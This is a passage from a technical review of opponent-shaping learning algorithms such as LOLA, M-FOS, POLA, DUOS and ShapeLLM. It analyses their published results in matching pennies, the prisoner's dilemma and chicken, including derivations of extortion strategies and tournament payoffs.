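The gain depends on the learner's step size. Let $x_k$ and $y_k$ be how far the shaper and the learner lean towards heads in episode $k$, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). The shaper averages $x_ky_k$, and the learner's update is $y_{k+1}=y_k-s\,x_k$, with $s=0.4$ in the example. Squaring the update and rearranging gives

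$$x_ky_k=\frac{y_k^2-y_{k+1}^2}{2s}+\frac{s}{2}x_k^2.$$

When the shaper's payoffs are summed over many episodes, the first term cancels except for its first and last values, so the shaper's long-run average is $s/2$ times the average of $x_k^2$. The average is lower if the learner reaches one of the limits, −1 or 1, and has to stop there. The shaper can therefore average at most $s/2$ in the long run, and a learner that takes smaller steps loses less.

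Lu and colleagues found a cycle of this kind when they plotted M-FOS against a naive learner. M-FOS kept steering the learner's policy back to where M-FOS could exploit it, and changed its own policy before the learner caught up. When trained with PPO, M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against the naive learner, 0.19 against LOLA and 0.22 against M-MAML. When trained with the genetic algorithm, it averaged only 0.13, 0.10 and 0.17 against the same three opponents.

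### LOLA settles at even odds but can still lose

LOLA's extra term pulls a player back towards choosing heads and tails with equal probability. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs in self-play with exact gradients and found that LOLA learners played the equilibrium strategy in 98.8% of cases, compared with 0% for naive learners. When the players had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, the figures were 93.2% and 13.2%.

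However, reaching even odds is not by itself evidence of shaping. In *Searching with Opponent-Awareness*, Phan (2021) built LOLA's update into a planning algorithm that searches through possible future moves. Players using this planner approached the equilibrium in matching pennies with or without LOLA's extra term.

A learning rule that moves toward playing heads and tails equally often also gives up most chances to win. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, LOLA gradually approached this equilibrium against a naive learner and earned an average payoff of only 0.02. Foerster and colleagues had seen a similar result in a tournament against older learning algorithms, where LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies.

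It may seem odd that M-FOS can take almost as much from LOLA as from a naive learner. But LOLA still reacts to its opponent's last policy, and a shaper can anticipate that reaction. In the simplified game, a LOLA learner's update is

$$y_{k+1}=(1-c)\,y_k-s\,x_k,$$

where $c$ is the strength of the pull towards even odds. Suppose that the shaper again alternates between heads and tails. The learner then settles into a cycle in which it leans the wrong way by $s/(2-c)$ in every episode, which is slightly more than the naive learner's average of $s/2$. With $s=0.4$ and a look-ahead rate of 0.1, $c$ is 0.16 and the shaper earns about 0.22 per round. The pull brings LOLA closer to even odds before each update, so the same reaction carries it further to the other side. It helps against another learner that is also circling, but not against a shaper that switches sides at the right moment.

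### COLA at high look-ahead rates

COLA outperforms LOLA in this game only when the look-ahead rate is high. Willi and colleagues tested the algorithms on a single round of matching pennies, with the log-odds of heads as each player's only parameter. At a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates.

The $xy$ game discussed earlier explains most of this. Close to even odds, the value of matching pennies is approximately $uv/4$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two players' log-odds, so the game behaves like the $xy$ game with the look-ahead rate divided by four. The second and third columns below show the factor by which one update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium under this approximation. A factor below 1 means the players get closer to equilibrium. The last two columns show the consistency losses that Willi and colleagues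 measured.

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA: distance multiplied by | COLA: distance multiplied by | LOLA's consistency loss | COLA's consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.000009 | 0.000003 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 138.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

At a rate of 1, the two methods are almost the same. Above about 3.5, LOLA's steps overshoot the equilibrium so far that they push the players away from it. SOS must also diverge above a rate of 4, since it diverges in the $xy$ game above 1. The calculation assumes that COLA's networks have learned the linear solution near the equilibrium, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

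Willi and colleagues also compared several update rules and found that, at a rate of 10, the players' losses tended to vary less during learning under the more consistent rules.

### A language model that wins almost every round

The largest gain in matching pennies comes from ShapeLLM. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that the shaper averaged 0.99 and the naive learner −0.99, so the shaper won more than 99% of the rounds. When two naive learners played each other, they averaged −0.03 and 0.03.

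On average, half the outcomes were two heads and half were two tails. If each run had the same split, the learner chose heads half the time and still lost nearly every round. Choosing each side equally often protects a player only if the opponent can't predict the next choice. For example, a learner that switches sides after every round plays heads half the time, but a shaper that sees the last round can predict every choice.

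The learner's failure to escape is harder to explain, since doing the opposite would have won it nearly every round. Its policy may have become so close to deterministic that it hardly ever tried the other side. PPO learns only from the actions a player takes, so such a learner would get little evidence that the alternative was better. In that case, the result would depend partly on poor exploration, and a learner that kept experimenting might lose much less.

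The score is also not comparable with M-FOS's 0.20, which includes the episodes spent baiting the opponent.

Garcia Segura and colleagues found that learners that started near even odds were no harder to shape than others, contrary to what they had expected. The shaper averaged 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99 against learners that started out choosing heads about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. In the simplified game, a naive learner at even odds moves away from them as soon as the shaper favors heads or tails, which may be why starting there gives no lasting protection.

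### The tournament: exploiting naive learners is not enough

The table shows results from the tournament run by Lee and colleagues. Each entry is the row player's average reward per round against the column player, over both roles. "M-FOS-H" is the version of M-FOS that sees only past play.

| | SHAPER | DUOS | M-FOS-H | POLA | M-FOS | LOLA | Naive | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | – | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
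| DUOS | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| M-FOS-H | −0.15 | −0.01 | – | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| POLA | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | – | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| M-FOS | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.12 | – | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.16 | – | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Naive | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.47 | 0.02 | – | −0.20 |

M-FOS took 0.47 from the naive learner, more than twice what it took in the original experiment. The naive learner's larger steps are a likely reason, since they also make it easier to exploit in the simplified game. M-FOS-H took nearly as much, 0.40, so exploiting a naive learner doesn't require direct access to its policy.

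But M-FOS lost 0.35 to SHAPER and finished fifth. To exploit a learner, M-FOS has to play one side of the coin more often than the other, and it then keeps the same policy for a whole match. SHAPER adapts after every round, so it can respond to this during the match. M-FOS had also trained only against naive learners, so it had never played an opponent that punished this bias.

SHAPER won the tournament although it took only 0.13 from the naive learner. In Lee and colleagues' reproduction check, it earned 0.72 in one role and 0.76 in the other. SHAPER may have learned to exploit a different kind of naive learner. Its listed training settings suggest that it trained against one that estimates its gradient from sampled rounds, whereas the tournament's naive learner computes its gradient exactly.

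POLA's version gained almost nothing against the naive learner, and its largest loss to any opponent was 0.01, against SHAPER. Its only sizeable gain was 0.12, against M-FOS. These scores suggest that it usually stayed close to even odds.

A player that always chose heads or tails with equal probability would have scored zero in every pairing. LOLA and the naive learner both averaged below zero, so they would have done better with this fixed strategy than by learning. Adding such a player to the tournament wouldn't change the sign of anyone else's average, so it would have finished sixth out of eight, ahead of those two.

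### Training against exploiters

DUOS was the only entrant that SHAPER didn't beat, and Lee and colleagues credit part of this to the exploiters they added as opponents in the later rounds of training. Exploiters receive DUOS's current policy before each match and then choose their own. In matching pennies, an exploiter gains exactly what DUOS loses, so training against strong exploiters directly targets DUOS's weaknesses. Training DUOS against copies of itself couldn't do this, because the copies' average payoff is always zero.

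Lee and colleagues measured the effect by training a new exploiter against DUOS. They define exploitability as the exploiter's payoff minus what an equilibrium player would get, which is zero. Exploitability fell from 0.376 before the extra training to 0.144 afterwards, so the exploiter's win rate dropped from about 69% to 57%. It fell in all ten runs, with five training seeds in each of the two roles.

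The improvement carried over to other opponents. Before the extra training, DUOS lost to M-FOS, M-FOS-H and SHAPER. Afterwards it beat all three, though M-FOS-H and SHAPER only narrowly, and its tournament rank rose from fourth to second. DUOS is still more exploitable than a player that always chooses at even odds, whose exploitability would be zero but who could not have won 0.19 from the naive learner.

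### What Advantage Alignment's formula implies

Duque and colleagues did not test Advantage Alignment in matching pennies, so the following is a derivation from their formula and not an experimental result. In a zero-sum game, a round that goes better than average for one player goes worse by the same amount for the other. The two advantages are therefore exact opposites, $A_2(t)=-A_1(t)$, and the formula becomes

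$$A_1^*(t)=A_1(t)+\beta\gamma\,G(t)\,A_2(t)=\big[1-\beta\gamma\,G(t)\big]A_1(t).$$

The extra term now only rescales the player's ordinary advantage according to how well earlier rounds went, instead of adding a separate goal. After good rounds, $G$ is positive and the player learns more slowly, and after bad rounds, $G$ is negative and the player learns faster.

Suppose both players are close to even odds, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$. Advantages from before the last round average out, so $G$ averages about 0.9 after a win and −0.9 after a loss. The player therefore learns at 19% of the normal speed in states that follow a win and at 181% in states that follow a loss. If $\beta$ is above about 1.23, the factor after a win is negative, and the player learns to do worse in those states. This is an extreme case of the formula's usual effect, which is to reward the opponent for an earlier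 mistake, and in a zero-sum game the player loses as much as the opponent gains.

An older family of algorithms called WoLF, for "win or learn fast", also learns slowly after success and quickly after failure. Foerster and colleagues included it in their tournament. But WoLF measures success by comparing its current policy with its average past policy, not by the outcomes of recent rounds, so its convergence results don't apply to Advantage Alignment.

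The formula's average update is still zero when both players choose heads exactly half the time. The algebra doesn't show whether they would reach that point from elsewhere, because a learner with rescaled steps can still move in circles.

The version Duque and colleagues ran has a weaker effect because it divides the sum of past advantages by $1+t$. After 20 rounds, the last result changes the learning speed by only about 4% at $\beta=1$. Late in a long episode, this version should behave almost like a naive learner, and a shaper like M-FOS could probably exploit it in the same way.

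## The prisoner's dilemma: cooperation between equals, extortion of weaker learners

In matching pennies, a shaper's gain always comes out of the other player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can do better than a naive learner would either by bringing about mutual cooperation or by getting the other player to cooperate while the shaper defects much of the time. Two shapers of the same kind have often ended up cooperating, but only under favourable conditions. Against naive learners, the strongest algorithms have mostly earned the higher payoff.

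Most of the experiments below use the payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2, where cooperating always costs a player one point and gives the other player two. If the players cooperate in shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the rounds (with later rounds discounted as usual), their average payoffs are

$$V_1=-2-x_1+2x_2,\qquad V_2=-2-x_2+2x_1.$$

The two players' published scores are therefore enough to work out how often each one cooperated. If the scores are equal, each player's cooperation rate is that score plus 2.

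### LOLA pairs and tit-for-tat

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA learners with exact gradients. By the end of training, the pairs averaged −1.06 per round, so they cooperated about 94% of the time. Naive pairs averaged −1.98, or about 2% cooperation. Most LOLA learners had learned tit-for-tat.

When the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17, with a standard deviation of 0.34 between runs. This wide spread suggests that some pairs failed completely, rather than that every pair fell slightly short. If 17% of the pairs always defected and the rest always cooperated, the average would be −1.17 and the standard deviation 0.38.

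Foerster and colleagues also report that LOLA players used tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time and naive learners 20.8%, both with exact gradients. The payoffs are a clearer measure of cooperation, because these percentages can't be the share of pairs that ended up cooperating. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average payoff would have been about −1.8 instead of −1.98.

### POLA with tabular and neural policies

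These LOLA learners had tabular policies, which store one number for each state. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three ways of representing a memory-one policy: a table, a small neural network, and the table with its log-odds mixed by an invertible matrix. The results below are probabilities of cooperating in the standard game, averaged over 20 runs and both players. The player's own last action again comes first in each pair of letters.

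| Method and policy | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD | Cost of one defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, table | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| LOLA, mixed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.84 |
| Outer POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 1.84 |
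| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| Outer POLA, mixed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.36 |

The last column is a calculation from these averages. Suppose the player in the table has just cooperated, and its opponent defected in that round but will cooperate from now on. Compared with having cooperated all along, the opponent loses

$$\frac{2\gamma\,(p_{CC}-p_{CD})}{1-\gamma\,(p_{CC}-p_{DC})}$$

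in later rounds, with $\gamma=0.96$. The defection itself gained it one point, so a policy makes defecting unprofitable only if this cost is above 1.

LOLA learned perfect tit-for-tat with a table and mostly defected with a neural network. With the mixed table, it learned to cooperate only after being exploited. This rewards a defector, but LOLA rarely reached that state because it almost never cooperated otherwise. Outer POLA learned to reciprocate in all three cases, but it was more forgiving with the neural network, cooperating 45% of the time with an opponent that had just exploited it. At that rate, an opponent that defects loses only slightly more than it gains. Defecting may well have benefited the opponent in some of the 20 runs, since the reported 45% is an average.

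Zhao and colleagues counted a run as having found tit-for-tat if the players earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and cooperated less than 65% of the time after the other player defected. The second condition is lenient, because in the standard game a player that otherwise follows tit-for-tat has to forgive less than about 48% of defections to make defecting unprofitable. Zhao and colleagues call their thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and the probabilities of cooperating in each state are better evidence.

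Neural LOLA's behaviour also depended heavily on how much cooperation was worth. Each player received $cf/2$, minus 1 if it cooperated, where $c$ is the number of players who cooperated. Setting $f=4/3$ gives the standard game after rescaling, and as $f$ falls to 1, the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection shrinks to zero. After a round of mutual cooperation, neural LOLA cooperated again 97% of the time at $f=1.6$, 41% in the standard game and 3% at $f=1.1$. Outer POLA with a neural network stayed at 99% or more throughout. LOLA with a plain table found tit-for-tat at every tested value of $f$ above 1, so neural LOLA's failures come from how the policy is represented and not from the game alone.

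The gap between the methods was also clear when Zhao and colleagues gave both players recurrent networks, which let them remember the whole game, and had them play 50 rounds at a time. POLA-DiCE pairs almost always cooperated, while LOLA-DiCE pairs often learned to defect throughout. To check that POLA's cooperation was conditional, the researchers matched the trained players with a program that always defects, and they mostly defected against it. Results were similar when POLA had to infer the other player's policy from its actions. The comparison covers ten runs. The researchers also tried eight values for the step size that LOLA assumes its opponent uses, but found none that worked better.

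### COLA's noisy version of tit-for-tat

COLA pairs defected at a look-ahead rate of 0.03, as did every other method that Willi and colleagues tested at that rate. At a rate of 1, COLA learned a policy they describe as qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat but noisier, and the players' total payoff was close to the best possible. They nevertheless write in their introduction that COLA doesn't find tit-for-tat. Taylor LOLA, exact LOLA and SOS all found tit-for-tat at a rate of 1.

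Noise can be very expensive for tit-for-tat players because one mistaken defection sets off a chain of retaliation. Suppose that two of them each do the opposite of what they intend with probability $\varepsilon$. In round $t$, counting from zero, each cooperates with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^{t+1}.$$

With errors in 1% of moves and a discount factor of 0.96, the pair averages −1.17 instead of −1. With errors in 5% of moves, it averages −1.37. COLA's nearly optimal total therefore suggests that most of its noise came from players sometimes cooperating after a defection, which ends a chain of retaliation instead of starting one.

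These results do not show an advantage for COLA over LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA cooperated at a high enough look-ahead rate despite its wrong model of its opponent, and COLA's better model was not enough to produce cooperation at a low rate.

### M-FOS, DUOS and Advantage Alignment in self-play

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, M-FOS pairs trained with the self-play curriculum scored −1.01 on average, compared with −1.09 for LOLA. Most of the final M-FOS policies were close to tit-for-tat. The average includes all 100 updates, so the players must have cooperated almost from the beginning. They could do this because an M-FOS learner chooses a whole new policy at each step instead of moving gradually away from a random one.

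DUOS has to move gradually. Lee and colleagues found that two copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% of the final rounds. Copies from different training runs showed similar learning curves, so it is unlikely that they cooperate only because they share an accidental habit. The M-FOS pairs in the same comparison give no evidence on this point, because the two learners in each pair had trained together.

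Other algorithms did much worse against their own copies in that tournament. Converted back into payoffs, the published scores are roughly 1.8 per round for the tournament's version of LOLA, 1.6 for SHAPER and 1.1 for its version of POLA, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1. These LOLA and POLA learners had to estimate their opponents' policies from 20 rounds of play, and their scores include the early matches. In the original papers, the players that cooperated almost perfectly had better information and had finished training.

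In experiments by Duque and colleagues, pairs of Advantage Alignment players learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this result. Although the players can remember the whole game, the published chart groups their actions only by what happened in the previous round, so it can't show whether they retaliate for more than one round or treat an opponent who defects repeatedly differently.

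### The incentive to switch algorithms

If a person could choose which learning algorithm plays on their behalf, would they want LOLA? Foerster and colleagues measured every pairing of naive learning and LOLA, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Naive | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice whichever of the two algorithms the opponent uses, and two players who both choose it get the best outcome in the table. Choosing between these algorithms for the prisoner's dilemma is therefore not itself a prisoner's dilemma.

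Second-order LOLA, which predicts that its opponent will take a LOLA step, earned −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, which earned −1.14. Both earned less than two ordinary LOLA learners do against each other. Foerster and colleagues took this as encouraging evidence that LOLA is hard to exploit, but noted that an adversary might exploit it by searching widely through possible strategies instead of following gradients.

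In Lu and colleagues' experiments, M-FOS scored higher than any other method against every opponent. Against LOLA, for example, it scored −0.73, while a second LOLA learner scored −1.09. It was the only algorithm to average more than −1, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation, and it did so against every opponent except another M-FOS learner. But M-FOS was trained separately for each opponent, so it isn't a single option as LOLA is, and someone who didn't know which opponent they would face couldn't count on all of these results.

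### How extortion works

A player can average more than −1 only if the other player cooperates more often than it does. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a fixed memory-one policy can make it worthwhile for a self-interested learner to cooperate more often than its opponent. Their extortion strategies enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs that favours the extortioner, whatever the other player does.

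A simple example uses a weakened form of tit-for-tat. The extortioner cooperates with probability $r$ after the other player has cooperated, and never after it has defected. Over a long game, its cooperation rate is then $x_1=r\,x_2$. Putting this into the payoff equations gives

$$V_1+2=(2-r)\,x_2,\qquad V_2+2=(2r-1)\,x_2,$$

and dividing one by the other gives

$$V_1+2=\chi\,(V_2+2),\qquad \chi=\frac{2-r}{2r-1}.$$

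Here −2 is the payoff for mutual defection, so the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always $\chi$ times the other player's gain. With $r=1$ the strategy is tit-for-tat, $\chi$ is 1 and the players gain equally. With $r=5/7$, $\chi$ is 3:

| Other player cooperates | Extortioner's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 |
| Half the time | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always | −0.71 | −1.57 |

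(These figures ignore discounting. With $\gamma=0.96$ they hold exactly if the extortioner defects in the opening round and cooperates with probability 0.744, which is $5/7$ divided by 0.96, after the other player has cooperated.)

The other player earns most by always cooperating, even though three quarters of the joint gain over mutual defection goes to the extortioner. The extortioner's share approaches the whole gain as $r$ falls towards one half. A naive learner follows its own gradient towards full cooperation and cannot refuse. Lu and colleagues point out that a player aware that its opponent can change policy might refuse to cooperate. It would lose 0.43 points per round here by refusing, but the extortioner would lose 1.29, which might lead the extortioner to adopt a fairer policy.

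An extortioner can demand only so much, because below $r=1/2$ cooperating lowers the other player's payoff, and that player does best by defecting. Against an opponent that insists on at least −2, the most any policy can earn is −0.5, its average payoff when both players cooperate in half the rounds and it alone defects in the other half.

### A learner that always finds its best reply

To see whether M-FOS could learn extortion, Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that sees the policy M-FOS is about to use and takes a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply before the episode begins. Because the opponent finishes learning before play starts, M-FOS can't exploit delays in the opponent's learning. To earn more than −1, M-FOS has to use a policy to which the opponent's best reply is to cooperate on terms that favor M-FOS.

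M-FOS averaged −0.71. Lu and colleagues plotted the payoffs possible under its policy, and the points lay almost on a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under extortion. The score also happens to match the example above, in which the extortioner gains three times as much as the other player. If M-FOS used a policy like that and its opponent always cooperated, the opponent earned about −1.57.

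The score is still some way below the limit of −0.5. One likely reason is that the opponent finds its reply by gradient steps. As $r$ approaches one half, the opponent gains less from cooperating and its gradient weakens, so even a thousand steps might not bring it to full cooperation. If so, M-FOS would earn more with a less greedy policy.

### Below the payoff for mutual defection

Against M-FOS, which averaged −0.51, the naive learner averaged −2.14. That is worse than the −2 any player can guarantee itself by always defecting, and worse than extortion leaves a cooperating opponent, which is more than −2. Lee and colleagues reproduced the experiment and got nearly the same result, with the naive learner at about −2.17.

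The payoff equations imply that the naive learner earns less than −2 exactly when the shaper cooperates less than half as often as the learner does. The table gives the cooperation rates implied by Lu and colleagues' published scores. "GA" stands for the genetic algorithm.

| Pairing | Payoffs | First player cooperates | Second player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA and naive | −1.30, −1.52 | 55% | 63% |
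| M-FOS (GA) and naive | −0.75, −1.69 | 63% | 94% |
| M-FOS (PPO) and naive | −0.51, −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| M-FOS (PPO) and LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | 98% | 97% |
| M-FOS (GA) and LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | 36% | 82% |

Both versions of M-FOS got the naive learner to cooperate about 95% of the time. The version trained with the genetic algorithm cooperated enough in return that the naive learner did better than it would have against another naive learner. The naive learner did worse against the PPO version, which cooperated only 40% of the time. The usual headline result comes from the PPO version.

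M-FOS keeps the learner at −2.14 by alternately luring and exploiting it, changing its own policy each time before the learner has adjusted. A fixed policy could not do this to a competent learner, because the learner would eventually learn to defect.

LOLA exploits the naive learner much less. It cooperated 55% of the time and the naive learner 63%, and both earned more than two naive learners playing each other. LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it does not plan to build up an opponent's cooperation over dozens of episodes and then exploit it. Its objective contains only its own payoff, so its milder behavior seems to come from this short horizon rather than a preference for a fair split.

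### LOLA can be exploited too

LOLA fared about as badly against the M-FOS version trained with the genetic algorithm as the naive learner did against the version trained with PPO. But LOLA and the PPO version cooperated almost all the time.

Both training algorithms had the same objective, to maximise M-FOS's own total payoff, so PPO failed to find the better strategy. This fits the warning that a wide search might find strategies that gradient methods miss. Once PPO has reached steady cooperation with LOLA, small changes may only provoke retaliation, whereas the genetic algorithm can jump to a very different strategy.

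But the genetic algorithm did worse than PPO against the naive learner, earning −0.75 compared with −0.51. Lu and colleagues report the better of the two for each opponent, which is a fair way to show what M-FOS can do to LOLA but a weaker guide to what a user should expect from a single training run. Someone who had tried only PPO would have concluded that M-FOS and LOLA cooperate.

M-MAML, which starts close to tit-for-tat and then learns naively, was also vulnerable to M-FOS. It earned −1.86 against the version trained with the genetic algorithm and −1.52 against the version trained with PPO. A good starting policy gives a learner little protection if a shaper can later lead it away from that policy.

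### A language model that takes almost everything

Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained an even more lopsided result with ShapeLLM. Their shaper averaged 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.10, in a game that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other three, so the same kind of calculation shows that the naive learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%.

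The naive learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, ten times what it got. As in matching pennies, poor exploration may explain why it didn't learn to do this. The shaper's 3.96 doesn't account for any reward it gave up during training, so it is not directly comparable with scores that include the whole learning process.

### The tournament against naive learners

The tournament run by Lee and colleagues does count every match. Mutual cooperation pays 3 in its version of the game, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5. The naive learner's results varied widely:

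| Opponent of the naive learner | Opponent's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA's version | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS-H (sees only past play) | 3.13 | 1.83 |
| LOLA's version | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 1.93 |

LOLA's version again exploited the naive learner least, and the pair came close to steady cooperation. POLA's version exploited it nearly as much as M-FOS's did, which is surprising for a method introduced as a more reliable way to learn reciprocity. Both LOLA and POLA look only one update ahead, but LOLA takes a single gradient step on its objective at each update, while this version of POLA takes up to 5,000 small steps to get as close as it can to the best policy. The extra steps may be enough for POLA to find something like extortion, where LOLA only begins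 to move towards it.

These results also show that an algorithm can learn to reciprocate with a copy of itself without learning to spare a weaker learner. The POLA experiments that produced tit-for-tat all paired POLA with POLA. POLA has a reason to keep cooperating with an opponent that retaliates, but much less reason to keep cooperating with a naive learner.

Of the algorithms compared, only Reciprocator earned less than the naive learner it faced. Its reward includes a bonus for repaying what the other player has done to it, so it doesn't simply maximise its payoff in the game.

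### When two shapers meet

The same algorithms do badly against one another. M-FOS and SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, M-FOS and POLA's version 1.43 and 1.36, and POLA's and LOLA's versions 1.39 and 1.34. These scores are all much closer to 1, the payoff for mutual defection, than to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. LOLA's version did a little better against M-FOS and SHAPER, earning 1.53 and 1.77, but no pairing among these four reached 2.

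Extortion gives a simple reason. If both players cooperate with probability $r$ after the other has cooperated and never after a defection, their cooperation rates over a long game must satisfy

$$x_1=r\,x_2,\qquad x_2=r\,x_1,$$

and for any $r$ below 1 the only solution is zero. Each player returns a little less cooperation than it received. With $r=5/7$, two players who start by cooperating do so with a probability of only 19% five rounds later. Over a 20-round match with the tournament's payoffs, they would average about 1.42 each. That is close to what M-FOS and SHAPER earned, although their actual policies may have been quite different.

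M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, so they had never faced an opponent as extortionate as themselves. DUOS had also trained with copies of itself, and its pairings wasted less of the available payoff. It scored 1.73 to M-FOS's 2.00, 1.93 to SHAPER's 2.13, and 2.58 to the 2.76 of LOLA's version. The last pairing came close to mutual cooperation. DUOS scored slightly less than its opponent each time, but more than most shapers scored against one another. These results, together with the 3.96 it earned against the naive learner, put it in first place.

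DUOS's willingness to cooperate doesn't seem to make it easy to exploit. Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter against it, as they had in matching pennies, and the exploiter earned only 0.08 points per round more than plain tit-for-tat did against DUOS. The extra training against exploiters, which helped so much in matching pennies, had no clear effect here, since the exploiter's advantage over tit-for-tat was only 0.11 without it.

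### Is it the policy or the way it changes?

Fixed and changing extortion policies can both make a naive learner cooperate, so high cooperation alone doesn't prove that a player is shaping its opponent's learning. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two cases for DUOS with a frozen-policy control, in which the same naive learner plays against DUOS's final policy from the first match on.

| | DUOS keeps changing | Last policy held fixed |
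|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's payoff, all matches | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's payoff, all matches | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The difference had the same sign in all five training runs. DUOS's last policy benefits DUOS only against a learner that earlier policies have already made cooperative. A learner that faces the last policy from the start soon defects, and ends up better off than one that faced the earlier policies first.

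The control tests only one fixed policy for each lifetime, so by itself it doesn't rule out that a different one, such as a well-chosen extortion strategy, could have produced just as much cooperation. The naive learner's payoff also suggests that a fixed policy doesn't explain the cooperation. The cooperation rates and DUOS's payoff in the last match imply that the naive learner earned only about 0.6 in it, although always defecting would have guaranteed 1. After 49 large updates against a fixed opponent, a learner should normally earn at least 1.

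## Chicken: shapers win against learners that yield and crash into each other

In chicken, a shaper can exploit a naive learner with a threat alone, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to reward the learner first. If one driver goes straight often enough, the other does better by swerving, and a naive learner's gradient leads it to swerve. The driver going straight then earns the game's highest payoff in almost every round. That driver needs no memory and never has to change its policy, so whoever commits to going straight first usually wins, although the two crash if both commit.

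### How strong the threat has to be

A learner does better by swerving if the shaper goes straight more than 1% of the time with the payoffs of Lu and colleagues, 14% with those of Garcia Segura and colleagues, and 50% with those of Lee and colleagues. The threshold is lower when a crash is worse, so the shaper can go straight less often and still give the learner a reason to swerve. A severe crash also makes a naive learner yield faster, because the learner's step is proportional to what it gains by swerving.

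### Who commits first

With the payoffs of Lu and colleagues, the two drivers' scores add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, which costs each of them 100. Let $c$ be the share of rounds that end in a crash, and let $w$ be the share in which only the first driver goes straight minus the share in which only the second does. Then

$$V_1=w-100c,\qquad V_2=-w-100c,$$

so the published scores are enough to work out both numbers. (The smallest crash rates are rough, because the scores are rounded.)

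| Pairing | Scores | First driver's lead, $w$ | Crashes, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA and naive | 0.94, −0.97 | 0.96 | 0.02% |
| M-FOS and naive | 0.97, −1.03 | 1.00 | 0.03% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.94, 0.87 | −0.91 | 0.04% |
| M-FOS with a chosen opening, and LOLA | 0.5, −1.5 | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| M-MAML and LOLA | −0.42, 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.01% |
| Two M-FOS learners | −0.01 each | – | 0.01% |
| Two LOLA learners | −85.96 each | – | 86% |

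In chicken, LOLA does almost as well as M-FOS against the naive learner, although M-FOS earned far more than LOLA against the same learner in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS's advantage in that game came from planning many updates ahead. Chicken requires little planning, because once the naive learner has yielded, the shaper only has to keep going straight.

M-FOS lost to LOLA because LOLA committed to going straight first. Both started from random policies, and Lu and colleagues found that after a single update LOLA usually went straight with high probability. M-FOS could then either swerve for −1 or crash for −100, so its score of −0.94 was close to the best it could get.

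When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it won, with a published score of 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5. Suppose that M-FOS goes straight from the first match, while LOLA starts at even odds. They crash with probability one half in that match, which lowers each driver's average over 100 matches by half a point. If LOLA swerves in the other 99, M-FOS averages 0.495 and LOLA −1.495, which round to the published scores. LOLA swerves because a naive gradient step in log-odds hardly changes the policy of a driver who is certain to go straight. LOLA's shaping term is then close to zero, and its ordinary gradient pushes it toward swerving.

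M-MAML also chooses its opening policy, and it lost to LOLA by much less than the naive learner did.

### Why LOLA crashes into itself

Each LOLA learner expects the other driver to give way, as a naive learner would, so both go straight.

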